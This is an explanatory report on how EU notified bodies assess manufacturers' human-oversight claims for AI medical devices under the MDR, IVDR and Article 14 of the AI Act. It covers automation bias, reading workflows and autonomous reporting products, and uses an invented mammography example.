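# Evidence for Human Oversight in Notified Body Assessment of AI-Enabled Medical Devices

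## Notified bodies, human oversight and the rules that apply

Most artificial intelligence in medicine is software that reads patient data and gives a clinician something to act on, such as a box around a suspicious spot on a chest X-ray, a warning that a ward patient may be developing sepsis, or a proposed tumour outline for radiotherapy. In the European Union, such software usually counts as a medical device, and its manufacturer may sell it only after showing that it is safe and performs as intended. As part of their case, many manufacturers accept that the software will sometimes be wrong but argue that a trained clinician looks at each output and will catch the errors that matter.

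A notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state, assesses most AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale in the European market. Two sets of rules are relevant to this work. The device regulations apply now and deal with human error in general terms. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has an article on human oversight that specifically mentions over-reliance on AI, but that article does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

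### Notified bodies and the devices they assess

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the medical device regulation (MDR), manufacturers themselves declare that a device meets the requirements and then put the CE mark on it. The EU has no central agency that approves medical devices as the Food and Drug Administration does in the United States. Regulation 2017/746 (IVDR) does the same as the MDR for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood and tissue. For nearly anything above the lowest level of risk, the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body. National authorities designate and supervise these bodies and notify the European Commission of each designation, hence the name. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees.

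Whether a device needs a certificate depends on its risk class. The MDR's classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Software is usually classified under Rule 11 in Annex VIII, which is based on how much harm a bad decision could do. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default, class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I. The IVDR has its own classes, A to D.

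Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body, as do those in classes B, C and D under the IVDR, according to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), a committee of member state representatives. Ordinary class I software does not, nor does a device that a hospital builds for its own use under the Article 5(5) exemption. So a company selling software that flags lung nodules needs a certificate, while a university hospital that has trained a similar model and runs it only on its own wards may not need one.

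Rule 11 covers information that a person uses to make a decision, so a manufacturer cannot avoid assessment by arguing that a doctor makes the final decision.

Conformity assessment, the certification procedure, usually has two parts. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, the procedures by which the company designs, tests and monitors its products. It also assesses the technical documentation, the file in which the manufacturer shows that the device meets each applicable requirement. The number of files it assesses depends on the device class. In class III, it assesses the file for every device. Before issuing a certificate in the lower classes, it assesses the files for at least one representative device per generic device group in class IIb and at least one per category of devices in class IIa. MDCG expects the same sampling rules to hold once the AI Act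 applies. A certificate can therefore cover a class IIa device whose evidence on oversight no assessor has read yet.

### Human oversight and automation bias

Human oversight is the ability of people using an AI system to understand, question, override or stop it. Manufacturers often want to claim that users will also act on this ability, for example that a radiologist will notice when the software has missed a fracture and correct the report. Such a claim is about what users actually do, so it can be false even when the screen is clear, the override button works and the user is an expert.

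One reason it can be false is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automation in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, distinguished two kinds of error it causes. Both could occur in a radiology reading room.

Suppose that software for marking possible nodules on chest X-rays puts a box around a healed scar. The radiologist would have dismissed the scar on her own, but the box makes her doubt herself, and the patient has a needless CT scan. This is an error of commission, because she followed wrong advice. On the next image, the software misses a small nodule behind the collarbone. The radiologist is used to the boxes being in the right places, so she looks less carefully at the unmarked areas and reports the image as normal. She has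 made an error of omission by missing something that the device did not flag.

An override function lets a radiologist delete a box wrongly drawn around a scar, but it doesn't help her find a nodule the software has missed. To find the nodule, she has to search the image properly herself when nothing prompts her to. Whether missing it counts as an error of omission or commission depends partly on the wording of the output. If the software prints "no abnormality detected", a radiologist who accepts this has strictly speaking made an error of commission, because she followed wrong advice, though the nodule is missed either way. A manufacturer can therefore infer little about how often clinicians find what the software has missed from evidence of how readily they reject false alarms.

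### What the MDR requires

Annex I of the MDR sets general safety and performance requirements that every device must meet. Several of these are relevant to a clinician who is supposed to catch errors, although the MDR has no article on human oversight and does not use the term "automation bias".

Section 3 of the annex requires the manufacturer to run a risk management system throughout the device's life. The manufacturer must identify known and foreseeable hazards, estimate the risks that arise in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and control those risks. It must also revisit its estimates when data from the market call them into question. ISO's *Deltas MDR MDD*, which compares the regulation with the older directive on medical devices, describes this wording as new and closer to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices. It is surely foreseeable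 that a clinician will stop checking after three months of good results, whether that counts as misuse or use error.

Section 4 ranks the ways of controlling a risk, and manufacturers have to take them in order:

1. eliminate or reduce the risk through safe design and manufacture;
2. where appropriate, add protection measures, including alarms, against risks that remain;
3. provide information for safety, such as warnings, and where appropriate train the users.

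The cheapest oversight measure, a sentence in the instructions for use telling the clinician to verify every result, ranks lowest in this order. A reading workflow that hides the software's marks until the radiologist has recorded her own opinion would rank highest. Section 4 also requires the manufacturer to judge the remaining risk from each hazard acceptable and to tell users about that risk.

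Section 5 covers use error. Manufacturers must reduce, as far as possible, the risks from the device's ergonomic features and the environment in which people will use it. They must also take account of users' technical knowledge, experience, education and training. The MDR does not define use error, but the usability standard IEC 62366-1 defines it as a user action or lack of action that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. This includes errors of omission. Under section 8, manufacturers must minimise all known and foreseeable risks, and those that remain must be "acceptable when weighed against the evaluated benefits".

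For software, section 17 also requires that the device work repeatably and reliably, and that its developers follow the state of the art in life-cycle management, risk management, verification and validation. If the software is intended for a phone or tablet, the design must allow for the size and contrast of the screen and for the light and noise around the user. Section 23, which covers information, requires the instructions for use to state the device's intended purpose, intended users, performance and residual risks, and any special training or qualifications the user needs. The IVDR has equivalent provisions in its Annex I, in section 16 for software and section 20 for information.

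An assessor can infer from these provisions that a manufacturer must provide evidence about clinicians' behaviour. If the manufacturer's risk file relies on the radiologist to find missed nodules, her check is a risk control, and the manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable given how that control works in practice. But Annex I of the MDR does not expressly require data on how often users catch a device's errors, and a manufacturer could plausibly respond to section 5 with a clear interface and a training course. MDCG acknowledges more generally that the device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

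### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body under the MDR or IVDR and the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it. These duties therefore cover roughly the devices that notified bodies already assess. A 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude device features that only assist the user or save time, unless their failure would endanger someone.

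The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's article on human oversight, as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the Act's word for manufacturers, to design high-risk systems with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 2 sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. They come in two forms: those the provider builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those it identifies for the "deployer" to carry out.

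Paragraph 4, the core of the article, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", do five things.

- (a) They can properly understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor how it runs, so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A radiologist would need to know, for example, that a nodule detector does badly on images taken with a portable machine at the bedside.
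- (b) They can remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". It singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits nearly all diagnostic AI.
- (c) They can interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist. A score of 0.8 might be a probability of disease or only a ranking, and the clinician has to know which.
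- (d) They can decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They can intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Paragraph 5, on checks by two people, concerns remote biometric identification and has no bearing on medical devices.

An assessor can check points (d) and (e) by looking for an override in the product, but points (a) to (c) concern what the user is thinking. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies effective human oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. Standards and quality thresholds suit documentation, cybersecurity and the accuracy of outputs. Oversight depends on the particular person, system and setting, so a checklist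 of interface features cannot show whether it works.

Point (b) requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but not to reduce the bias or show that users still catch errors. A warning in the training slides might satisfy it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, that authorities will have trouble enforcing a duty of awareness, and that the focus on providers gives too little weight to design and working context as causes of the bias. They also ask whether the law should have regulated the risk of automation bias directly. Article 14 can still be read more strictly, because paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. If users know about automation bias but still miss the device's errors, the device would be unlikely to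 meet that requirement.

The reference to "output" is also ambiguous. It plainly covers errors of commission, but it covers errors of omission only if the absence of a mark counts as an output. That seems the sensible reading, since a radiologist takes an unmarked image to mean that the software found nothing. Point (a) offers another basis for including errors of omission, because it refers to detecting malfunctions.

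The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* explains that the "deployer" in a hospital is the institution, not the individual doctor, because the role depends on having authority over the system's use. The MDR's "user" is the person who uses the device. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a manufacturer's oversight claim assumes a second reader or ten minutes per scan, only the hospital can provide these. Article 14 allows the manufacturer to rely on such a measure if it identifies the measure beforehand and the measure is suitable for the hospital to carry out.

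### What MDCG 2025-6 adds

The main official guidance on how the two laws fit together is *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers that the European Commission published on 19 June of that year. MDCG wrote it jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, the corresponding group of member states for the AI Act. According to its disclaimer, the document's views are not binding and do not represent the Commission's official position. It still matters in an assessment because Annex VII of the MDR requires notified bodies to consider guidance documents.

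Three of the answers deal with oversight. In its answer to Question 18, on what the laws require, MDCG says that the AI Act legally requires manufacturers to design in suitable oversight mechanisms. The system should have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its human operator, and people must be able to intervene in critical decisions. Manufacturers will need to clearly define and document the oversight mechanisms and provide appropriate instructions for use. The Finnish medicines agency, Fimea, gives manufacturers much the same account.

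Question 19, on whether human oversight can count as part of existing risk management, is more useful to an assessor working under today's rules. MDCG answers that it can. Because oversight reduces risk, a manufacturer can treat it as a risk management measure and apply the MDR's order of priority to it: safe design first, then protection measures and alarms, then information for safety. Human oversight therefore has a basis in device law as well as in the AI Act. A notified body that accepts this answer can assess the clinician's check as it would any other risk control, including by asking whether the manufacturer tried the stronger options before relying on a warning.

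The same answer also warns against too much oversight. MDCG uses the example of robotic surgery, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview also gives as an example of high-risk AI. A surgeon supervising the robot can override it in various ways. But during a critical part of an operation, the design of a highly autonomous system should not allow a human intervention that would leave the patient at risk. More power to intervene is therefore not always safer, and the manufacturer has to determine the right amount in its risk assessment. Point (e) of Article 14 is compatible with this, since it requires a halt in a *safe* state.

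Question 20 concerns the individual's rights. The device regulations require informed consent from participants in clinical studies, and the AI Act extends the duty to inform to ordinary use. Deployers and affected persons should have enough information to understand the system's capabilities, limits and risks.

In the three answers, MDCG does not mention automation bias, describe a test or set a figure for how many errors users should catch. It comes closest to asking for evidence in the answer to question 24, on clinical evaluation. There it interprets the AI Act as introducing a requirement to validate high-risk devices in terms of human oversight, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not specify how. In the answer to question 17, MDCG notes that all three regulations require manufacturers to apply usability engineering and document it.

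### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the European Parliament's final vote, 423 members were in favour, 57 were against and 174 abstained, according to its press release of 16 June, *AI Act* (2026). The law firm Cooley dates the adoption of the final text to 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postpones the high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices, including those in Article 14, to 2 August 2028.

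| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force. Notified bodies under device law may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months. |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on meeting the AI Act and product law together are due. |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts on limiting duplicate requirements are due. |
| Late January 2028 | The 18-month period for notified bodies ends. |
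| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties, including Article 14, apply to AI in medical devices. |

Until then, notified bodies assess oversight mainly under the MDR and IVDR. A manufacturer that submits a file in December 2026 must meet the Annex I requirements on use error and risk control, and may use Article 14 as a guide to later requirements.

Some devices will stay outside Article 14 for longer than that. If a manufacturer has lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the deadline, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption probably matters less for AI devices than for hip implants, because AI developers tend to update their products, but it does give manufacturers some reason to get a product certified early and then avoid changing it.

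The 18-month period in which notified bodies may work under their existing designation ends about six months before the duties begin. By then, a body that wants to assess devices against Article 14 needs a designation under the AI Act, for which it can apply at any time. The amendment is meant to make this easier by providing a single application and a unified assessment for bodies that want both designations.

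The amendment also leaves open how much of Article 14 will apply to medical devices. The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. Article 14 is within that range, so the Commission will have to decide by August 2027 whether the MDR's provisions on use error protect patients as well as the AI Act's article on oversight does. It would be hard to argue from the text alone that they do. Article 26, which requires the hospital to assign competent people, is outside that range and stays unchanged.

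### The missing standards

Manufacturers normally show that they meet EU requirements by following harmonised standards, which are European standards with a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Medical devices have long-established standards for risk management (EN ISO 14971) and usability engineering (EN 62366-1), and notified bodies refer to both when they ask about AI.

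The AI Act standards, which a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing, are late. Legislators gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. When they adopted the amendment that postponed them, in summer 2026, manufacturers still had no finished standard for meeting Article 14. In the same amendment, they also asked the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and a product law. These are to build on the general AI standards, so they will presumably come later still. National guidance, such as the Article 14 guideline from the Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA, fills part of the gap, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

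The content of a standard on oversight is also an open question. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, and hold both providers and deployers accountable. That would push manufacturers to measure what users do. A standard that listed interface features would be much easier to audit, but a device could meet it in full even if users accepted the device's errors.

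### The proposed revision of device law

The rules could change again before August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission published a proposal, COM(2025) 1023, to simplify the MDR and IVDR. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for AI devices. The AI Act would apply to them only to a limited extent, and notified bodies would deal with AI-specific requirements within the ordinary conformity assessment.

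Annex I of the AI Act has two sections listing the product laws the Act interacts with. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, which currently includes the MDR and IVDR. For products under Section B, each product law has to include corresponding requirements of its own instead. Parliament tried to move the MDR and IVDR to Section B during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, but the compromise it reached with the Council, the body of national governments, on 7 May 2026 left them in Section A.

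The separate revision of device law reopens the question of whether devices stay under the AI Act. Parliament's public health committee has approved its version, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it largely retains the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The revision becomes law only if Parliament and the Council agree on a common text. When they last negotiated this question, they kept devices under the Act.

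Industry associations, including MedTech Europe and Germany's BVMed, have pressed for a single regulatory route through device law. They object mainly to duplication. A manufacturer of diagnostic AI already runs a risk management process and a quality management system and compiles a technical file for a notified body, and the AI Act requires all of these again in slightly different terms. The Act lets manufacturers combine the two sets of requirements in one technical file and one quality system, and MDCG strongly encourages them to do so. But they still have to comply with both laws, and wait for two sets of standards and guidance, for the same product.

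The TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, some of which run notified bodies, is among the opponents of taking medical devices out of the AI Act's direct reach. The argument against the change is that device law does not cover everything the Act does. The recitals of the 2026 amendment describe the Act's requirements as addressing risks inherent to AI, such as bias, unpredictable model behaviour and lack of transparency, and as complementing the product laws without duplicating them. If that is right, the change removes protection unless legislators add the missing requirements to device law. Supporters and opponents both have a commercial stake in the outcome.

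The effect on human oversight depends almost entirely on that rewriting. The amendment moved machinery to Section B, but it also obliged the Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to the annex of the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. If device law were treated the same way, assessors would find the substance of Article 14 in a different place, and little else would change. Otherwise, they would have only the MDR's provisions on use error and whatever they can infer from them. On oversight, the objection seems the stronger of the two arguments because there is little duplication. The MDR has nothing that corresponds to points (a) and (b) of Article 14, although much of it corresponds to the AI Act's rules on risk management and documentation.

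### What notified bodies have published

Assessment reports are confidential, and notified bodies do not publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting a manufacturer's evidence. Article 109 of the MDR requires everyone involved in applying the regulation to protect commercially confidential information and trade secrets. For class III devices, the manufacturer must write a public summary of safety and clinical performance, which the notified body checks, but most diagnostic software is in lower classes and has no such summary. Outsiders therefore cannot look up which oversight claims have succeeded or failed. The best substitutes are two documents in which the notified bodies set out what they expect to see.

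The first is Team-NB's questionnaire *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, issued it jointly with IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies, on 14 November 2024. It replaced an earlier questionnaire that IG-NB had developed alone through several versions. The questions cover the life of a device, from the skills of the development team to decommissioning, and most include references to the MDR, the IVDR or a standard.

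On oversight, assessors may ask whether the manufacturer has characterised the intended users, including the level of human oversight, and whether it has described the working environment, including stress, shift work and changing colleagues. They may also ask whether it has assessed the risk that users misunderstand the explanation of an output. The most direct question, listed under usability validation, is whether the manufacturer assesses "whether users blindly trust the product or check the results." This goes beyond the wording of Annex I and beyond awareness in the sense of Article 14. The notified bodies published the question when the AI Act was three months old and, by their own account, before they had considered the Act's specific requirements.

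The questionnaire is not binding, and Team-NB and IG-NB do not claim that it is complete. They describe the questions as a reference to what they consider best practice, and say that certification is decided case by case. The questions cover the manufacturer's processes and set no specific requirements for the product. A manufacturer can therefore answer yes to the question about blind trust even though the questionnaire does not define what result would be good enough. Team-NB and IG-NB announced that a comprehensive revision would cover the AI Act.

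The second document, Team-NB's *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026), is broader. Its fourth version, dated 21 April 2026, runs to 92 pages and covers the whole technical file for every kind of device under the MDR. Members of the association drew it up from more than twenty guides that individual notified bodies had been using. It includes chapters on risk management, software validation, usability and clinical evaluation, and part of the evidence for an oversight claim can fall under each. The guidance says that manufacturers should link each protocol and report to the numbered risk it addresses in the risk assessment, because a simple collection of test reports does not show that a device meets the requirements. This general demand applies directly to oversight claims.

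This guidance is also not binding. It is based on the notified bodies' own interpretation of the MDR and treats the standards it cites as voluntary. Manufacturers may show conformity by other means if they reach an equivalent level of safety and performance. Each notified body also reserves the right to request more than the document lists, so a manufacturer that follows the whole 92-page document may still get further questions about its users.

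## Stating the oversight claim so that it can be tested

Many manufacturers describe the clinician's role only by stating that the software supports the physician, who makes the final decision. This is usually true as a statement about responsibility, but an assessor cannot test it because no result could show it to be false. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software left it unmarked has still made the final decision, as has one who accepts every output without looking at the image.

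An oversight claim is a manufacturer's statement that a specified user will notice and correct certain device errors. It is testable if a study could show that users fail to do so.

### An invented example

The mammography software, an invented example, outlines suspicious-looking areas on screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. One radiologist reads each examination with the outlines on screen from the start and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software sometimes outlines harmless tissue and sometimes fails to outline a visible cancer.

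Using a single reader matters because nobody else will find what the radiologist overlooks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that single reading is mainly an American practice and that other countries have two people review each mammogram. A European clinic would lose that second check if it dropped its second reader when it bought the software.

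A bad version of the manufacturer's claim might run as follows:

> The software assists radiologists in detecting breast cancer. The radiologist reviews all results and remains responsible for the final diagnosis.

"Reviews all results" could mean that she looks only at each outline, or that she also searches the rest of the image. On the first reading, she could miss every cancer the software missed and the claim would still be true.

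### The parts of a testable claim

To set up a study of human oversight, a tester would need to know who oversees the device, which errors they should catch, what information, time and power to act they have, and how often they must succeed. The MDR contains no such list, but the study could not be set up if any of these items were missing.

"Radiologist" covers both a breast specialist who reads thousands of screening mammograms a year and a generalist who occasionally fills in. In their questionnaire, the notified bodies ask for users' training, technical knowledge and "level of human oversight". Team-NB does not define the last phrase, which could mean how closely the user supervises the software or how closely a senior colleague supervises the user, so a careful manufacturer will describe both.

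The errors need a definition that a tester can apply. Some cancers do not show on a mammogram, and it would be unfair to count those against the radiologist. The manufacturer might count a cancer as visible if most of an expert panel, knowing where it later appeared, can see it on the original image. False outlines and missed cancers also need separate figures.

The best reason to expect a human to catch the software's errors is often that the human has information the software lacks. *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, an explainer by the X-ray software maker Oxipit, points out that radiologists know a patient's medical history while an AI application has only the image. In breast screening, the most useful additional information is probably the woman's previous mammograms. If the workstation doesn't display them, the radiologist has little information beyond the image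 that the software has already analysed.

An oversight claim can easily omit the time available for each reading. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reader study in which radiologists took 146 seconds per examination without AI and 149 seconds with it. Results obtained at that pace may not hold in a clinic that allows one minute. The claim should also cover the stress, shift work and changing colleagues that the questionnaire asks about, because a tired reader searches less thoroughly and a newcomer has not yet learned where the software tends to fail.

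The overseer must also be able to act before the error harms the patient. If clinic policy lets radiologists recall a woman only when the software has outlined something, a radiologist who notices a cancer the software missed cannot recall the woman.

Finally, the claim needs a required catch rate, the share of the device's errors that the user notices and corrects. No user catches every error, and a radiologist who catches one in ten still meets a claim that the user "will catch errors". The manufacturer should say whether the rate is an average across users or a minimum for each user, since the average can be high even if one reader catches almost nothing.

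### Reading first, then seeing the output

Which errors a clinician can catch depends heavily on when she sees the device's output and whether she sees the case at all. The most protective arrangement is for her to record an opinion before the software shows its output.

The GEMINI study of breast screening, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), used a version of this. Two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's output. If their final decision was not to recall the woman but the AI flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram again with the AI's regions of interest on screen. The AI could therefore trigger another review but could not cancel a recall the humans had decided on.

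In such a workflow, the radiologist should find the cancers that the software misses about as often as she would without it. She might find slightly fewer if she relaxes, knowing the software will look afterwards. False alarms remain a problem at the second look, when an outline drawn by the software may lead her to recall a woman she had rightly cleared. If the workflow also lets her withdraw a recall at that point, she may abandon a correct finding because the software did not flag it.

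The manufacturer then needs evidence of how accurately the intended users read unaided, proof that the software withholds its output until they have saved an opinion, and data on how they change that opinion after seeing the output. If the system stores both opinions, the manufacturer can collect these data easily and keep collecting them after the sale.

### Reading with the output on screen

The mammography software and many other detection aids work this way. The radiologist can still catch both kinds of error in principle, since she sees the whole image. But the outlines influence where she looks, so her unaided accuracy no longer shows what she would catch when using the software.

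An overall improvement in accuracy doesn't show it either. In the reader study that *ESR Essentials* cites, AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, from 83% to 86%, and their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, from 77% to 79%. In an invented example, a device outlines 90 of 100 cancers. Without the device, radiologists find 77 of those 90 and 6 of the 10 it misses, or 83 in all. With it, they find 83 of the 90 but only 3 of the 10, or 86 in all. Sensitivity rises by three points, but the catch rate for cancers the device missed falls from 60% to 30%.

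The device in this example may well be worth having because it helps radiologists find more cancers, but its manufacturer could not claim that they reliably make up for its misses. To support that claim, the manufacturer has to show radiologists cases in which the output on screen is wrong and count how often they correct the error.

What users know about the source of an opinion may also matter. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examines a workflow in which AI does the first reading and the second reader knows whether the first was by AI or by a colleague, partly to uncover biases that arise from this knowledge. If a clinic displays the source, a test that hides it would not represent that clinic's practice.

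### Letting the device sort cases

In some workflows, the software's output determines how much human attention a case gets. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) defines two such workflows for programmes with double reading. As a "supporting independent reader", the AI replaces the second human reader whenever it agrees with the first, on recall or no recall. In "double reader triage", it replaces the second reader only when they agree on no recall. In both workflows, a second person reads the case if the AI and the first reader disagree.

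The first reader still sees every mammogram and can catch any visible cancer that the AI misses. If she misses it too, nobody looks again, so her oversight should be judged by how often both miss the same cancer. Suppose that each misses 10 of 100 cancers. Both will miss about one of the same cancers if their misses are unrelated, but it could be as many as 10 if they both miss the same faint tumours. Separate accuracy figures for the AI and for radiologists don't show how much their misses overlap, so the manufacturer needs paired readings of the same cases.

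Results from one sorting scheme may not carry over to another. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, using AI as an independent reader changed recalls by −20% to +90%, depending on how often AI and humans disagreed and how the programme resolved disagreements. "AI as second reader" is therefore too vague for an oversight claim unless the manufacturer also specifies what happens after a disagreement.

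Other software only changes the order of the worklist, for example by moving suspected brain haemorrhages to the top. A radiologist eventually reads every scan and can catch every error, but perhaps too late. For such software, the claim needs to state a maximum waiting time for cases the software has wrongly put at the bottom, and the manufacturer needs data on waiting times in working hospitals.

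### Letting the device report some cases alone

ChestLink, a chest X-ray product that Oxipit launched in 2022, is certified in class IIb and issues final reports with no radiologist involved. It reports an image only when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and leaves the rest to the hospital's radiologists. Oxipit says ChestLink can automate up to 30% of the daily X-ray workflow. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit* page.

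The radiologist cannot catch an error in a report that ChestLink issues on its own, because she never sees the image. A treating doctor might still become suspicious if the patient does not recover, and staff might find the error in an audit. According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, an analytics page shows which cases the software has reported, with real-time updates and daily summaries. People can use this page to oversee the system as a whole, but most errors they find will already be in a patient's file. The manufacturer should state in its claim who checks these reports, how many they reread, and what result would lead them to switch the software off.

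The main evidence has to be the device's own error rate on the cases it reports. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024) tested an AI system on 1,670 chest X-rays from two Dutch medical centres. At a cautious setting, the system marked 314 as normal, but 60 of those were abnormal by the study's reference standard. At the setting its vendor recommended, it marked 753 as normal, and 311 of those were abnormal. Some of the abnormalities may have been trivial, but no radiologist would have reviewed the X-rays to judge that if the system had reported them alone.

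Before ChestLink reports on its own, Oxipit runs it on a hospital's past images and then has radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff validate its reports. Oxipit's chief executive said that a sensitivity of 99% had meant "zero clinically relevant errors" in the pilots, during which the software processed more than 500,000 images. This evidence is useful, but the result depends on who judged whether an error was clinically relevant. Automation bias could also have led the people validating the reports to miss some errors if they saw the word "normal" before they looked at the image. A comparison with readers who had not seen the report would be stronger evidence.

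ChestLink is no longer the only autonomous device to be certified. In *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, Skin Analytics announced a class III certificate in 2025 for software that clears patients without a doctor checking its work. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, describes a product that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. A manufacturer can therefore get a device certified without claiming that a clinician checks each result. This may be the more honest route for a company with very accurate software but weak evidence on users.

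### The same claim in every document

A manufacturer cannot confine its oversight claim to the risk file. Article 2(12) of the MDR defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation. Article 7 prohibits text and pictures that may mislead users or patients about the device's intended purpose, safety or performance.

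Suppose the manufacturer of the mammography software tells radiologists in the instructions to search the whole image, and promises on its website to halve their reading time. Both statements help define the intended purpose, but a radiologist may be unable to search the whole image in half the time. An assessor could well notice the conflict, because Team-NB expects manufacturers to submit all their promotional material for review against Article 7, with evidence for any claims in it.

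Oxipit's publications show how easily the wording of a claim can change. The company writes in its explainer that ChestLink has to be sure "without any doubt" that a patient is healthy, but the 99% sensitivity it gives in its announcement, though very high, leaves some doubt.

Notified bodies often find several versions of the intended purpose in one file, which Team-NB lists among the common causes of delay. It advises manufacturers to state the intended use only where that is compulsory, such as in the specifications, the clinical evaluation and the instructions. Manufacturers also need data for every user profile and environment that they do not limit or exclude. Team-NB gives the examples of using the device on a mountain top or in heavy rain. For the mammography software, a user profile of just "radiologists" requires data on those who rarely read mammograms. If the manufacturer has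 none, it should narrow the profile in every document, including the brochure.

### Why a disclaimer does not lower the class

Some manufacturers hope that a sentence about the physician's final decision will also put their software in a lower risk class. A German case shows that the physician's role does not guarantee this. A company had marketed a dermatology app as class I, without a notified body. Patients submitted photographs and questionnaire answers, and a dermatologist made every diagnosis. After a competitor sued, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg held on 20 June 2024 that the app was class IIa. According to A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*, the court interpreted "provide information" in Rule 11 to include merely passing information on.

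The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concludes that a manufacturer may not market a device placed in the wrong class, because the device has gone through the wrong assessment. Critics of the ruling object that the patient provides the information, and that the court's reading would make any messaging software used for diagnosis a class IIa device. Their objection is reasonable for an app that only forwards pictures, but it would not help a manufacturer whose software analyses them, as the mammography software does.

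The role of the information can still affect the class. A May 2025 working draft of MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), whose final version the Commission published that June, gives the following indicative classes for software that provides information for diagnosis or therapy:

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
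|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Manufacturers therefore have a reason to describe their software as merely informing the doctor. But in one MDCG example, an app that analyses a user's heartbeat and informs a physician of abnormalities is class IIb if the information is meant to guide the diagnosis, even though the physician makes it. The mammography software would probably also be class IIb, since its outlines guide the decision to recall. An assessor might argue for class III, where MDCG places software that analyses skin images to diagnose melanoma.

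### The example's claim, written well

With invented figures, the manufacturer of the mammography software could replace its two sentences with this:

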